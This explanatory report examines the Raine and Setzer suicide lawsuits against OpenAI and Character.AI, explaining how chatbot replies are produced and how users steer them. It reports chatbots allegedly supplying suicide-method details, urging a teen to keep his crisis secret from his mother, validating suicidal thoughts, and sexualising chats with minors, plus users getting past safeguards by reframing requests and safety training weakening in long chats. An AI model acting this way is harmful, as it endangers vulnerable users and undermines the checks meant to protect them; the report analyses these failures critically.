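# Vulnerable users steering chatbot conversations toward self-harm

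## How a chatbot conversation is produced and how a user can steer it

Since 2024, families have sued the companies behind the AI chatbots Character.AI and ChatGPT over the suicides of relatives who had confided in a chatbot. The cases follow a similar pattern, in which the company responds that the user misused the product. *OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused teenager’s suicide, claims 16-year-old misused chatbot* (Davies, 2025) reports that ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, said this in a court filing about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. The company blamed his death on his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. His parents' complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, calls the death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". Both are claims about what steered the conversation,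 and they are hard to judge without knowing what produces a chatbot's reply and how much a user can affect it.

Steering here means anything a user does that moves a conversation toward a particular kind of reply. The term implies no blame, and it covers asking a chatbot to be gentler as well as asking it for something dangerous. Misuse is narrower and means using a system to cause harm against its developer's intent. Ethics, the law and a company's terms of use differ on what counts as misuse, so a user may violate one without violating the others.

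Anyone in the United States who is thinking about suicide can call or text 988, the Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. In the UK, Samaritans answer on 116 123. For other countries, Befrienders Worldwide and the online directory Find a Helpline list local numbers.

### The lawsuits in order

- October 2024: The family of Sewell Setzer III, who died at 14, sues Character.AI.
- August 2025: Adam Raine's parents sue OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.
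- November 2025: OpenAI answers that ChatGPT did not cause the death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).
- January 2026: Character.AI and Google agree in principle to settle several families' suits, with no admission of liability in the filings, as reported by Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*.
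- By late February 2026: California's Judicial Council coordinates the ChatGPT cases in San Francisco as JCCP 5431, an order described in Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* and OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).
- October 2026: Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents families, announces three more suits against OpenAI.

By 1 December 2026, there were 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

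### What goes into a reply

These chatbots run on language models, programs that take in text and produce a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token is drawn from those the model rates as likely to come next. These ratings depend first on pretraining, in which developers train the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model trained this way can play many characters because it can predict what each might say.

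Developers then train the model to play one character, a helpful assistant. They may give it curated conversations to imitate, reward it for the kinds of replies people rate highly (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), and train it to follow a written specification. Lu and colleagues recorded the internal activity of three openly available models while the models played 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost. The roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the default assistant. The researchers also took two models that had not yet had assistant training and pushed their internal activity toward the assistant's. These models then increasingly described helpful kinds of people, such as therapists and consultants. The researchers conclude that later training moves a model toward the assistant but only loosely keeps it there.

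A model's training ends before the conversation starts, so after that only the text it receives varies, and users typically see only part of that text. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published document on how its models should behave, describes a conversation as a list of messages. Some come from OpenAI or from the developer of an application, and these hidden instructions are commonly called the system prompt. Others come from the user, the assistant itself, or tools such as a web browser. When instructions conflict, OpenAI's fixed rules outrank system messages, which outrank the developer's, which outrank the user's. The model should therefore use a blunter tone if a user asks for one, but it should not help the user self-harm. OpenAI adds that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document.

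When a ChatGPT conversation becomes too long for the model to process, the software shortens it, giving priority to the newest and most relevant material. The user may not know which parts remain. An early mention of suicidal thoughts should be kept, but that depends on whether the software ranks it as relevant.

Some text also comes from outside the current chat. ChatGPT has a memory feature and custom instructions, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) counts as parts of the product beyond the model. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described a separate store of safety summaries, which are short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier high-risk exchanges. The system keeps these notes for a limited time. Before that, a user could mention suicide in one chat and then make a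 request in a new chat, where it looked harmless. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that it was still researching how to respond appropriately across several conversations.

The last part is a set of safety classifiers, separate programs that sort text by risk. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), ChatGPT blocks replies that its classifiers identify as breaking the model's safety training, with stronger protection for minors and people who are not logged in. A harmful reply can therefore reach a user only if the model produces it and the classifiers fail to block it.

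### How each reply becomes input to the next

At each turn, the software adds the user's new message to the list of earlier ones and passes the whole list to the model. It then adds the model's reply to the list, so at the next turn the model takes in its own earlier words along with the user's. If a user writes that nobody at home understands them and the reply agrees, that agreement becomes part of the material from which later replies come, and the user has read it too. Because each reply depends on the messages before it, an excerpt from such a chat can mislead. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the Raine complaint used selective portions of chats that need more context.

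In psychiatry, *folie à deux* means two people sharing and reinforcing one delusion. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) apply the term to the extreme form of this loop in *Technological folie à deux*. They had one copy of an OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, play a user and another play the chatbot. Across 300 simulated conversations, paranoia on either side drove paranoia on the other, though a model playing a user is a weak stand-in for a person.

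In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) analysed 390,447 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. They used a language model to label whether each message endorsed a delusion, then fitted a statistical model in which each delusional message raises the odds that later messages will be delusional too. This effect decays exponentially at a rate λ, halving every ln 2/λ turns. They estimated four such effects: user on chatbot, chatbot on user, and each on itself.

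The user's influence on the chatbot was initially by far the strongest, with a coefficient of 5.68, compared with 1.25 for the chatbot's influence on the user. It also faded fastest, halving in 0.46 of a turn. The chatbot's influence on its own later replies took 2.52 turns to halve, and it accumulated because new delusional replies kept arriving before the earlier influence had faded. On average, this accumulated influence added 1.09 to the log-odds of a delusional reply, which roughly triples the odds, while the user's accumulated influence on the chatbot added 0.24. When the researchers removed the chatbot's influence on the user from their model, it fitted the transcripts significantly worse.

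This evidence concerns delusions, and suicidal thinking may follow a different pattern. The participants had also given their transcripts to a study of chatbot harms, so they do not represent users in general. The order of events does not prove cause either, because something outside the chat, such as a week without sleep, could drive both sides of the conversation. Within those limits, the result counts against the idea that a chatbot merely echoes a user whose course is already set. The result also fits poorly with OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which gives the assistant's earlier messages no authority. The model is not supposed to let those messages affect its reading of higher-ranking principles, but they are still part of its input.

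Lu and colleagues found that the latest user message played a larger role. They had AI-simulated users hold 100 conversations of up to 15 turns with each model in each of four areas. The models stayed close to the assistant character when helping with coding and writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI, though the simulated users were not trying to manipulate them. The content of the latest user message explained between 53 and 77 percent of the variation in how assistant-like the next reply was. This is compatible with the transcript study, in which the user's influence was strong and brief, and Lu's team note that the latest message itself depends on the earlier conversation. Disclosing emotional vulnerability was one of the things that moved the models away from the assistant character, so a user in crisis can change how a model behaves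 without requesting anything.

### Four kinds of steering

The argument in court is mostly about what users requested. The simplest case is a direct request, in which the user says they want comfort, information, help with a letter, or details about suicide. Safeguards are most reliable for these requests, at least early in a conversation. Since early 2023, OpenAI has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions, acknowledge the person's feelings and steer them toward help. Because the user's own words show the risk, it is hard to blame a harmful answer on the request being disguised.

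Persistence means asking again after a refusal. In most uses of a chatbot this is ordinary correction, and the *Model Spec* provides that a later instruction normally replaces an earlier one of the same rank. Rules against serious harm should not give way to persistence, but in practice they sometimes do. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows longer. In its example, ChatGPT gives a hotline number when the user first mentions suicidal intent but, many messages later, gives an answer that goes against its safeguards. The user in that example need not insist. A person who keeps talking for weeks may get the same kind of unsafe answer as one who repeats a refused request, so persistence is a poor guide to intent.

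A reframed request keeps the substance but changes the stated purpose or setting. If the change gets the request past a safeguard, it is a workaround. OpenAI's lawyers centred their answer on this, arguing that Raine repeatedly disguised his intentions to get round warnings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. How well a reframing works depends partly on how much weight the system gives to earlier messages. OpenAI reported that its May 2026 update improved safe responses by 50 percent in internal tests of long suicide and self-harm conversations, where earlier messages could change the meaning of a later request. The company gave no starting level, but a gain of that size implies that earlier versions missed a good deal of context. Intent is also harder to judge than the word "disguise" suggests. Some of the conversations in the study by Mehta and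 colleagues seem to have begun as role-play or fiction and gradually turned into real belief.

The fourth kind is writing the character that the model plays. Character.AI lets users create chatbots based on real or fictional people. The user writes a character definition, which sets the chatbot's name, personality and manner before anyone sends a message. Other users can then talk to the character too. ChatGPT users can do something similar by writing custom instructions or asking for a particular voice, and OpenAI lets them choose the tone and point of view within its safety limits. A user who writes a devoted companion has asked for devotion, but it is less clear that they have also asked for what such a companion might say to a suicidal person.

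### What the company controls and what the user controls

The company begins shaping a chatbot conversation long before it starts. OpenAI (2025) divides its safety work into model design and pretraining, later training, testing before release, and monitoring after release, when users begin talking to the model.

| Part of the system | Company | User |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and later training | Chooses the data, the methods and the behaviour to reward | Has no say during a conversation |
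| System prompt | Writes it or lets a developer write it | Usually cannot see it |
| Conversation so far | Supplies the model's side and decides how to shorten long chats | Writes the other side |
| Stored memory | Designs the feature and the separate safety notes | Supplies the facts and any custom instructions |
| Character definition | Hosts it and sets limits on it | Can write it |
| Safety classifiers | Sets what they detect and how readily they block | Has no access to the settings |

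Companies also control the product around the model. In October 2025 OpenAI described moving sensitive conversations to safer models and adding reminders to take breaks during long sessions. The same month Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters. OpenAI says that Raine needed a parent's consent to use ChatGPT and should not have bypassed its protections, but a clause in the terms of use affects a reply only if the company also builds it into the training, the system prompt, a classifier or the checks on who may use the product.

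None of this lets a company determine each reply in advance. OpenAI concedes that training cannot cover every situation and that a model may generalize from its training in ways nobody intended. A user's wording can create one of these situations. The company still chooses how readily the classifier blocks the resulting reply. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its classifiers had let through some content they should have blocked, usually because they underestimated its severity, and said it was adjusting the thresholds.

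## Adam Raine and ChatGPT: the family's account and OpenAI's answer

Adam Raine's parents and OpenAI draw opposite conclusions from the same record, his chats with ChatGPT from September 2024 until he died by suicide on April 11, 2025. Matthew and Maria Raine filed their *Complaint* (2025) on August 26, 2025, and their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) on October 22. OpenAI answered on November 25. Both complaints consist of allegations the family still has to prove, and the family's lawyers chose which parts of the chats to quote.

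The parents' claims include product liability, negligence and wrongful death. They want damages and a court order requiring OpenAI to verify users' ages, alert parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts, and automatically end any conversation that turns to suicide methods.

### The conversations as the family describes them

Adam lived in California with his parents and three siblings and was thinking about medical school. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, he began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for geometry, chemistry, history and Spanish. In October he used it to learn the driving rules for teenagers. He asked about universities, and by November also about music, jiu-jitsu and Japanese fantasy comics. His parents describe the replies as friendly and "always validating", and say ChatGPT frequently offered to keep talking. Many students might send messages like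 the ones his parents quote from these weeks.

Late that autumn, Adam asked why he felt lonely, bored and anxious but not sad. ChatGPT's reply explained emotional numbness and invited him to explore his feelings further. He wrote that his dog and his grandmother had recently died and that he felt nothing. In a conversation about whether life has meaning, he wrote that he lived for his family and wanted to see how their lives turned out. His parents object that these early replies kept him talking and never directed him to anyone else.

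In December he wrote that he never acted on intrusive thoughts but found it calming to know that suicide was possible. ChatGPT replied that he was not alone, had no reason to feel ashamed, and that many anxious people find similar thoughts comforting. The family argues that his message should have set off every safeguard OpenAI had. The reply acknowledged his anxiety but also presented the thought of suicide as a common way of coping with it.

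By January 2025 Adam was asking about suicide methods. The family alleges that ChatGPT repeatedly answered his questions with detailed information, sometimes adding crisis resources, and gave him more when he asked. According to the complaint, ChatGPT suggested that such questions might be for fiction before Adam gave that explanation himself.

ChatGPT's quoted replies are inconsistent. On March 10, Adam asked whether it considered him suicidal and wrote that he still held on to "a little hope". ChatGPT answered that he was describing suicidal ideation, meaning persistent thoughts of suicide, and that the part of him that hesitated was "worth listening to", much as a crisis counsellor might have. The family alleges that eleven days later, with the March 10 exchange still in his history, ChatGPT was answering specific questions about a method.

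Adam reported four suicide attempts to ChatGPT between March 22 and April 4. After the first, he wrote that nobody else knew. After the third, ChatGPT warned him that his life could be in danger and suggested medical attention. After the fourth, it gave first-aid advice, but when he played down his injuries, it moved on to his depression. His parents object that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor started any emergency procedure in response to these reports.

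On March 24, Adam asked ChatGPT whether anyone would notice a mark left by his second attempt, and the reply included advice on covering it. He then wrote that he had leaned toward his mother so that she would see the mark, and that she had said nothing. ChatGPT replied that this could feel like confirmation of his worst fears, and added, "You're not invisible to me."

On March 27, a few hours after reporting his third suicide attempt, Adam described a difficult talk with his mother about his mental health. ChatGPT answered that it was "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her about this kind of pain for now. Minutes later he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plan in his room "so someone finds it and tries to stop me". ChatGPT asked him not to leave it out and continued, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." It also offered to help him think about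 who might be safest to talk to in real life, or to "keep it just here, just us".

His parents read this as ChatGPT urging him to keep his suicidal thoughts secret. The complaint has an ellipsis between ChatGPT's request that he not leave the sign and the next sentence, so readers cannot tell whether ChatGPT gave a reason or suggested another way to get help. The missing words could soften the reply but seem less likely to reverse it, because Adam had said he wanted someone to stop him and ChatGPT told him not to do the one thing he had proposed.

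On April 6 Adam described a plan for his death, and the complaint quotes approving replies from ChatGPT. The next day he wrote that he wanted to go to the first day of school before acting and "maybe see if anything changes". In another exchange he wrote that he did not want his parents to think they had done something wrong, and that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. ChatGPT offered to help him write them a letter. The family's lawyers date this exchange to five days before his death in their opening summary but to April 10 in their chronology.

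Raine's family alleges that on his last night ChatGPT helped him get alcohol without waking his parents. Early on April 11 he sent it a photograph of his preparations and asked practical questions about them. ChatGPT answered even after he had made clear what the preparations were for. His mother found his body a few hours later.

The complaint quotes ChatGPT's last reply several times, with different cuts. In the chronology, the quotation ends with a passage that the family regards as encouragement. A later section on ChatGPT's design also quotes the words "before you lean into anything final" and "Let's just talk". The lawyers cite those words as evidence that the product was built to prolong conversations, but the words could also be a late attempt to get Adam to pause. None of the quoted versions mentions a crisis line.

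In September 2025, Matthew Raine summed up the seven months in testimony to Congress, saying that a homework helper "gradually turned itself into a confidant and then a suicide coach" (Fortune, 2025). By his description, ChatGPT steered the conversations. But in the quoted chats Adam usually raises suicide himself, and the family's stronger evidence is how ChatGPT replied when he did.

### What the usage figures measure

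The family's lawyers also give figures for how Adam's use changed.

| Measure alleged | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Chats a day | A few dozen in January 2025 | More than 300 by April 2025 |
| Time spent a day | Under an hour in December 2024 | Nearly four hours by March 2025 |
| Messages flagged for self-harm each week | Two or three in December 2024 | More than 20 by April 2025 |

Elsewhere in the complaint, the daily total reaches more than 650 messages. The two figures are consistent if 300 counts only Adam's messages and 650 also includes ChatGPT's replies. His sessions often ran past 2 a.m., and about two thirds of his conversations touched on mental health.

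His parents link the increase to a February 2025 revision of the *Model Spec*, which they say weakened the rules on suicide and self-harm. But they give figures only for the start and end of the increase, which don't show whether his use jumped after the revision or had been climbing steadily since December. A worsening crisis could also have led him to write more, whatever the rules were.

The lawyers count 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT, about six times as many. This may be evidence that the chatbot kept returning to the subject, but ChatGPT also usually writes several times as much as Adam in the quoted exchanges, and its total counts replies that name a suicide crisis line as well as harmful ones. The totals also don't show who brought the subject up each time, which matters more for deciding who was steering.

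According to the *First Amended Complaint*, OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them at more than 50 percent confidence and 23 at more than 90 percent. The family says the software also recognised injuries in photographs he sent in March and April, but gave his final photograph a self-harm score of zero. ChatGPT's memory recorded that he was 16 and that he had called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline".

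None of these flags ended a conversation or alerted his parents. The lawyers contrast this with a time ChatGPT refused Adam's request for an image of a famous person, citing its content policy. They do not explain how they obtained the moderation scores or identify any employee who saw them. If nobody at OpenAI looked at the scores, they show what the company could have detected rather than what its staff knew. That would still be a reason to criticize the design of the safeguards, but it would be a different accusation from the family's claim that OpenAI followed the crisis in real time.

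### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI called Adam's death a tragedy, but its main argument in court is that a "full reading of his chat history" shows that ChatGPT did not cause it (Carrier Management, 2025). Its argument about misuse is a fallback that applies only "to the extent that any 'cause' can be attributed to this tragic event", as quoted by Booth (2025) in *ChatGPT firm blames boy's suicide on 'misuse' of its technology*. Even then, OpenAI says that Adam's misuse caused or contributed to the harm "in whole or in part", which leaves room for other causes.

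In support, OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed Adam to "crisis resources and trusted individuals" more than 100 times. TechCrunch's *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* gives the period as roughly nine months. That is about two months longer than the family's dates allow, so OpenAI may be including some use before September 2024. According to The Decoder, OpenAI says he got past those warnings by disguising his requests.

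OpenAI also points to what Adam told ChatGPT about his life outside the chats. He said he had shown significant risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he first used it. According to the filing as quoted in MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), in his last days and weeks he told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people "with cries for help, which he said were ignored". On its website, OpenAI says its response includes "difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life circumstances" and that it limited how much sensitive evidence it cited publicly.

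The rest of the answer concerns the terms of use. Gizmodo lists three rules that OpenAI says Adam broke. He needed a parent's permission to use ChatGPT, and he was not allowed to use it for suicide or self-harm or to bypass its safety measures. OpenAI also cites a clause limiting its liability, under which users agree not to treat ChatGPT's output as their only source of factual information. The same clause puts use of the service "at your sole risk", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*.

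Of these rules, only the one against bypassing safeguards describes an act that could explain why a particular harmful reply appeared. The rule on parental permission concerns who opened the account, and if the family is right about the stored memory, ChatGPT had Raine's age on record while it kept replying. The ban on using ChatGPT for self-harm covers the same people OpenAI built its crisis messages for.

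Jay Edelson, the family's lead lawyer, called the filing "disturbing" and said OpenAI was blaming Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act". His argument is most convincing when applied to the length of the conversations. The family quotes *Model Spec* guidance that the assistant should not "change or quit the conversation" when a user raises mental health, and ChatGPT did keep talking. The argument is weaker when applied to information about methods, because the February 2025 version also said that the assistant must not "encourage or enable self-harm". If ChatGPT gave Adam that information, it broke OpenAI's written rules, and the family's better argument is that the company released a product that did not reliably follow them.

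### Where the two accounts agree and conflict

| Point | Family's account | OpenAI's account | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts before ChatGPT | Quotes Adam as having had them since about age 11 | Says they began years before he used ChatGPT | Agreed |
| Directions to seek help | Occasional, brief and often missing | More than 100 | Both accept that there were many; number and value disputed |
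| Adam's stated intentions | He declared them openly and often | He repeatedly disguised them | Disputed |
| People around him | ChatGPT drew him away from them | He said that they ignored his appeals | Disputed |
| Cause of death | OpenAI's design choices | Not ChatGPT; if anything, Adam's misuse | Disputed |
| Meaning of the quoted chats | They show a consistent pattern | They are selective and need context | Uncheckable while the transcripts are sealed |

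The family and OpenAI disagree less about the crisis messages than their public statements suggest. The family's lawyers write that when Adam said he intended to die, ChatGPT each time gently suggested he reach out for help and then continued the conversation. His father saw such messages "again and again" when he read the chats, according to a press report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. But the lawyers also say that ChatGPT often gave no warning.

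The Washington Post analyzed Adam's account data, which the family's lawyers supplied, and found 74 warnings against suicide, according to The Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT*. This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's figure, which could include replies that suggested talking to a friend but did not warn about suicide. Even by OpenAI's count, ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help only about once for every four messages that OpenAI's software allegedly flagged. Neither total shows whether ChatGPT gave a crisis number instead of harmful information or just before it, and the family alleges that it sometimes gave both.

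The dispute over whether Adam disguised his intent depends on how much he had already revealed to ChatGPT. Heise's *OpenAI* explains that the company relies partly on the parents' own lawsuit, which describes him getting past the safeguards. OpenAI argues that by doing so he broke its terms and relieved it of responsibility. The complaint includes at least one exchange in which ChatGPT first resisted a request, then answered after Adam gave a different purpose for it. But by then he had told ChatGPT that he fantasised about suicide and had prepared for it several times. He later reported his attempts, and on the last night he stated directly what his preparations were for. A false purpose may explain some of the harmful replies, but not those that followed a plain statement of intent, which the family says include the most serious ones.

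OpenAI claims that Adam's appeals for help were ignored, and the complaint describes a similar appeal, a mark that he hoped his mother would notice. That appeal was silent and indirect, and he had written two days earlier that only ChatGPT knew about his attempts, so the people around him may not have understood some of what he regarded as cries for help. But he had told ChatGPT in writing what the mark was and why he wanted her to see it. The family's claim that ChatGPT isolated him is also compatible with OpenAI's account, since someone who feels ignored may be especially receptive to a reply telling him that he has finally been seen.

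The clearest point of agreement between the family and OpenAI is that Adam had a history of suicidal thoughts. This means that ChatGPT did not create the risk, but it weakens the family's case less than OpenAI suggests, because they allege that ChatGPT made an existing crisis worse and gave practical help.

### The sealed transcripts

OpenAI filed the chat transcripts under seal, so the judge and the parties can read them but the public cannot. The company says it did this because the transcripts are sensitive. In an update on December 17, 2025, OpenAI wrote that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed and that the company would follow the court's decision on what to make public. The family's choice suggests that they do not expect the fuller record to destroy their case, but this is weak evidence because they still want to withhold a portion, and OpenAI has not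 said what that portion contains.

Making the transcripts public would settle some of the factual disputes. Readers could see what the ellipses in the complaint leave out, including in the exchange about the sign Adam wanted to leave. They could also see how often he hid his purpose, how often he stated it, and whether ChatGPT changed its answers when he did. And they could count how many crisis messages came with information about methods, which neither OpenAI's total nor the Post's shows.

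Even a complete transcript would not show what the people around Adam saw or did, only what he told ChatGPT about them. It also would not show what he would have done without ChatGPT, and people could still disagree about whether a reply comforted him, encouraged him or did both.

A trial would test the transcripts against other evidence, but the case has moved slowly. The Washington Post (2025) reported in late December that none of the wrongful-death suits against OpenAI had reached trial. In February 2026, Judge Stephen M. Murphy approved coordinating the California cases and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). By August, Judge Ethan P. Schulman was overseeing them and had approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves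 leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

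## Sewell Setzer and Character.AI: who is the author of a role-play character

Only Adam Raine and OpenAI shaped Adam's conversations. On Character.AI, the user who created the character usually shapes the conversation too, but never sees what the character goes on to say. In The Washington Post's *A teen contemplating suicide turned to a chatbot* (2025), a company spokesperson says that users generate almost all of the chatbots. Families suing the company say that it creates whatever those chatbots write, because its model largely determines how they behave. Both can be right, because a user can describe a character while the company's model writes its lines.

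### How users make a character

According to *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2024), the complaint filed by Sewell Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, the creator of a character fills in a form with a name, a one-line tagline, a description of up to 500 characters, a greeting and a definition. The definition can contain any text, but most creators who use it include sample dialogue. The creator then makes the character public, private or available only to people with a link.

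An invented character, a clock repairer called Tobias Fenn, shows how much this leaves open.

| Part | What the creator writes | What the model fills in |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Tobias Fenn | His age, accent and period |
| Tagline | Mends clocks, dislikes hurry | How he treats an impatient customer |
| Greeting | "Mind the step. Which clock has stopped?" | Every line after this one |
| Definition | He never discusses his brother. In a sample exchange, a customer wants a quick repair and he offers tea. | What happened to the brother, and what Fenn does if someone keeps asking |

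Suppose a customer brings in a clock that belonged to their grandmother, who has just died. Nothing in the form covers grief, so the model determines whether Fenn says something kind, talks about his own grandmother or goes back to the clock. If it gives him a grandmother, she becomes part of the conversation and may come up again. If the customer asks about the brother three times, the model has to follow either the creator's instruction or the customer's request.

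The person chatting can also write a persona, a description of themselves for the model to take into account, so that Fenn might treat an apprentice differently from a customer. They can ask for another version of a reply, edit a reply or rate it with stars. An edit puts the user's words under the character's name and can affect later replies, because the model works from the conversation so far.

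Character.AI's guide for creators, *Character Book*, lists four influences on a reply: the character's attributes, its training from conversations (such as star ratings), the user's persona and the current context. The list omits the underlying model, which supplies the rest. The guide warns that even a character carefully written to play a word game may follow the user if they change the subject.

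Garcia's lawyers tested how reliably characters follow their creators' instructions. In June 2024 a tester made one character who would never kiss anyone, one who refused to tell stories and one who never swore. The first kissed the tester after a few exchanges. When asked, the second immediately told a story and the third listed swear words, though less readily in a second chat. The lawyers conclude that creators have little control, and the tests support this. But in the last two tests, the model broke the creator's rule because the user asked it to, so they also show how much a user can steer a character.

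Many creators give the model very little information about their characters. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2026) covers about three million character pages collected between July 2024 and January 2025. A third had a long description and only 4 percent had a definition, although the count may miss definitions that creators kept hidden. When a character has a famous name, the model can draw on what it learned in training, so a creator who enters only "Albert Einstein" and a greeting will still give users a recognisable Einstein.

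### Sewell's conversations

Most of what is public about Sewell's chats comes from his mother's complaint and from *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), an order in which the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of her claims proceed. The court took her allegations as true for the purpose of that ruling, and they have not been tested at trial.

Sewell lived in Orlando and began using Character.AI on April 14, 2023, two weeks after he turned 14. App stores then rated it for ages 12 and up. Within a couple of months he had become withdrawn and left his school's junior varsity basketball team. Later that year he began paying $9.99 a month for the premium version. His parents found him a therapist, whom he saw five times in November and December. The therapist, who did not know that he used Character.AI, diagnosed anxiety and disruptive mood disorder and recommended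 less time on social media.

The complaint attributes his decline to the app. The timing fits, but he might already have been becoming unhappy and spent more time in a fantasy world as a result, so the dates alone cannot show which caused the other.

Setzer talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially one based on Daenerys Targaryen, and used names such as Aegon and Daenero. The role-play became romantic and often sexual, although his mother's lawyers say he mentioned his age in the chats. He wrote in his journal that he felt as if he had fallen in love with the character and that he could not go a day without it.

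The chatbot's messages about suicide varied. In one exchange in the court's order, Sewell promised the character that he would keep living, apparently in answer to a plea not to hurt himself. The chatbot made a similar promise, then asked him to stay faithful and ignore other women. In another conversation, it asked whether he had a plan. When he expressed doubts about what he was considering, it replied that doubts were no reason to hold back. The lawyers also say that the chatbot kept bringing up suicide after he had mentioned it, and that in 2023, when he repeatedly said he wanted to die, a chatbot responded by making the conversation sexual.

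A fictional lover could plausibly plead with him to stay alive, and the plea may have helped him that day. But it gave him a reason to live that depended on the character, and the request for fidelity tied him more closely to the character. Like the character, crisis counsellors ask whether a person has a plan, but they ask in order to decide what help the person needs, and no help followed here.

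On February 23, 2024, after trouble at school, Sewell's parents took away his phone, planning to keep it until the end of the school year. He found it on February 28 and wrote to the Daenerys character that he would come home. The reply asked him to do so soon. When he asked what would happen if he came immediately, the next reply encouraged him. Moments later, Sewell, who was 14, took his own life.

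Neither Sewell nor the character mentioned death in that last exchange. Read alone, it could be from a story about a traveller, and a safety classifier given only those lines could easily fail to flag them. But Sewell had discussed suicide with the same character before, which gave the words another possible meaning. Only the company's records could show whether the model still had those earlier messages as input.

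### Did Sewell write the romance?

Setzer wrote part of the role-play: he chose the characters, gave himself royal names and supplied his half of every scene. In the excerpts in the court's order, he returns the chatbot's affection and sometimes intensifies it, but the chatbot also leads. In a scene between an aunt and her nephew, it turned family affection into romance before he did, in a reply that also called him a child. His mother's lawyers selected these excerpts, so they cannot show who usually led.

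Sewell may also have written some of the words under a character's name. According to the complaint, the word "edited" appears below any reply that a user has edited, and some of Sewell's chats contain this label. The lawyers write that they cannot tell whether the original replies were more or less harmful, and that the company has or should have the originals. They believe the chatbot wrote the replies without the label. If so, editing could explain the labelled replies and perhaps some that came soon after, but it could explain ten months of romantic chats only if Sewell edited very often.

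Tests that did not involve Sewell also suggest that the model was a source of the romantic and sexual content. In August 2024 the lawyers opened an account in the name of a 13-year-old and talked to characters that the app recommended. One character turned a conversation sexual after the tester had addressed it as a parent. In that conversation, the tester wrote 80 words and the model wrote 4,135. Word counts do not show who led, but the tester's quoted lines express only a child's concern and affection. ParentsTogether Action, an advocacy group whose researchers also posed as children, logged 296 replies that it classed as grooming or sexual exploitation. Both groups were looking for harm, so their results do not show how often it occurs in ordinary use. But the results make it unlikely that a user had to be as inventive as Sewell for a character to engage in romance with a minor.

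Character.AI's best defence is that role-play requires a model to stay in character. A user who starts a love scene expects a lover's replies, and a character who keeps stepping out of the story spoils it. Dominic Perella, then the company's interim chief executive, told Axios that models for entertainment should be "fun to talk to". The company promised characters that were "good at pretending to be real", according to marketing quoted by the Kentucky Attorney General.

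This explains the tone of the replies, but the company still decided when a story should stop. By August 2024 it was interrupting scenes for sexual content. During the lawyers' test, a notice that the chatbot had produced something inappropriate appeared eight times. The company confirmed to The Washington Post that it added a notice directing users to a suicide crisis line only around October 2024. That was about two years after launch and nearly eight months after Sewell died. Such a notice appears outside the story, so the user can see where to find help while the character stays in role.

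Knowing when the notice should appear is harder. Sewell wrote under invented names in an invented world, and a line about a cruel world could have belonged to the prince he was playing. Software that reacts to every dark line would interrupt many stories. But when a message might be about the user rather than the character, the system can pause the scene and ask, and a wrong guess interrupts the user only once.

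### Juliana Peralta and a kinder character

Juliana Peralta's death suggests that the romantic role was not the main problem, since she confided in a friendlier character. Peralta, a 13-year-old honor roll student in Colorado, downloaded Character.AI in August 2023 and began talking to Hero, a chatbot based on a character from the video game *Omori*. She died by suicide that November, less than three months later.

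Reporters from The Washington Post and CBS each read about 300 pages of these chats. Juliana first wrote about friends who left her out and difficult classes. Over the following weeks she told Hero 55 times that she felt suicidal, according to CBS News' *A mom thought her daughter was texting friends before her suicide* (2025). That averages more than once every two days.

The chatbot, Hero, discouraged suicide. When she wrote about a suicide letter, it told her to stop and added, "We have to work through this together, you and I." It suggested that she tell people in her life how she felt and advised her to see the therapist her mother had booked. She died about a week before the appointment. Her parents allege in their lawsuit that Hero also repeatedly encouraged her to come back to the app, and that she came to feel she could no longer confide in family, friends or teachers.

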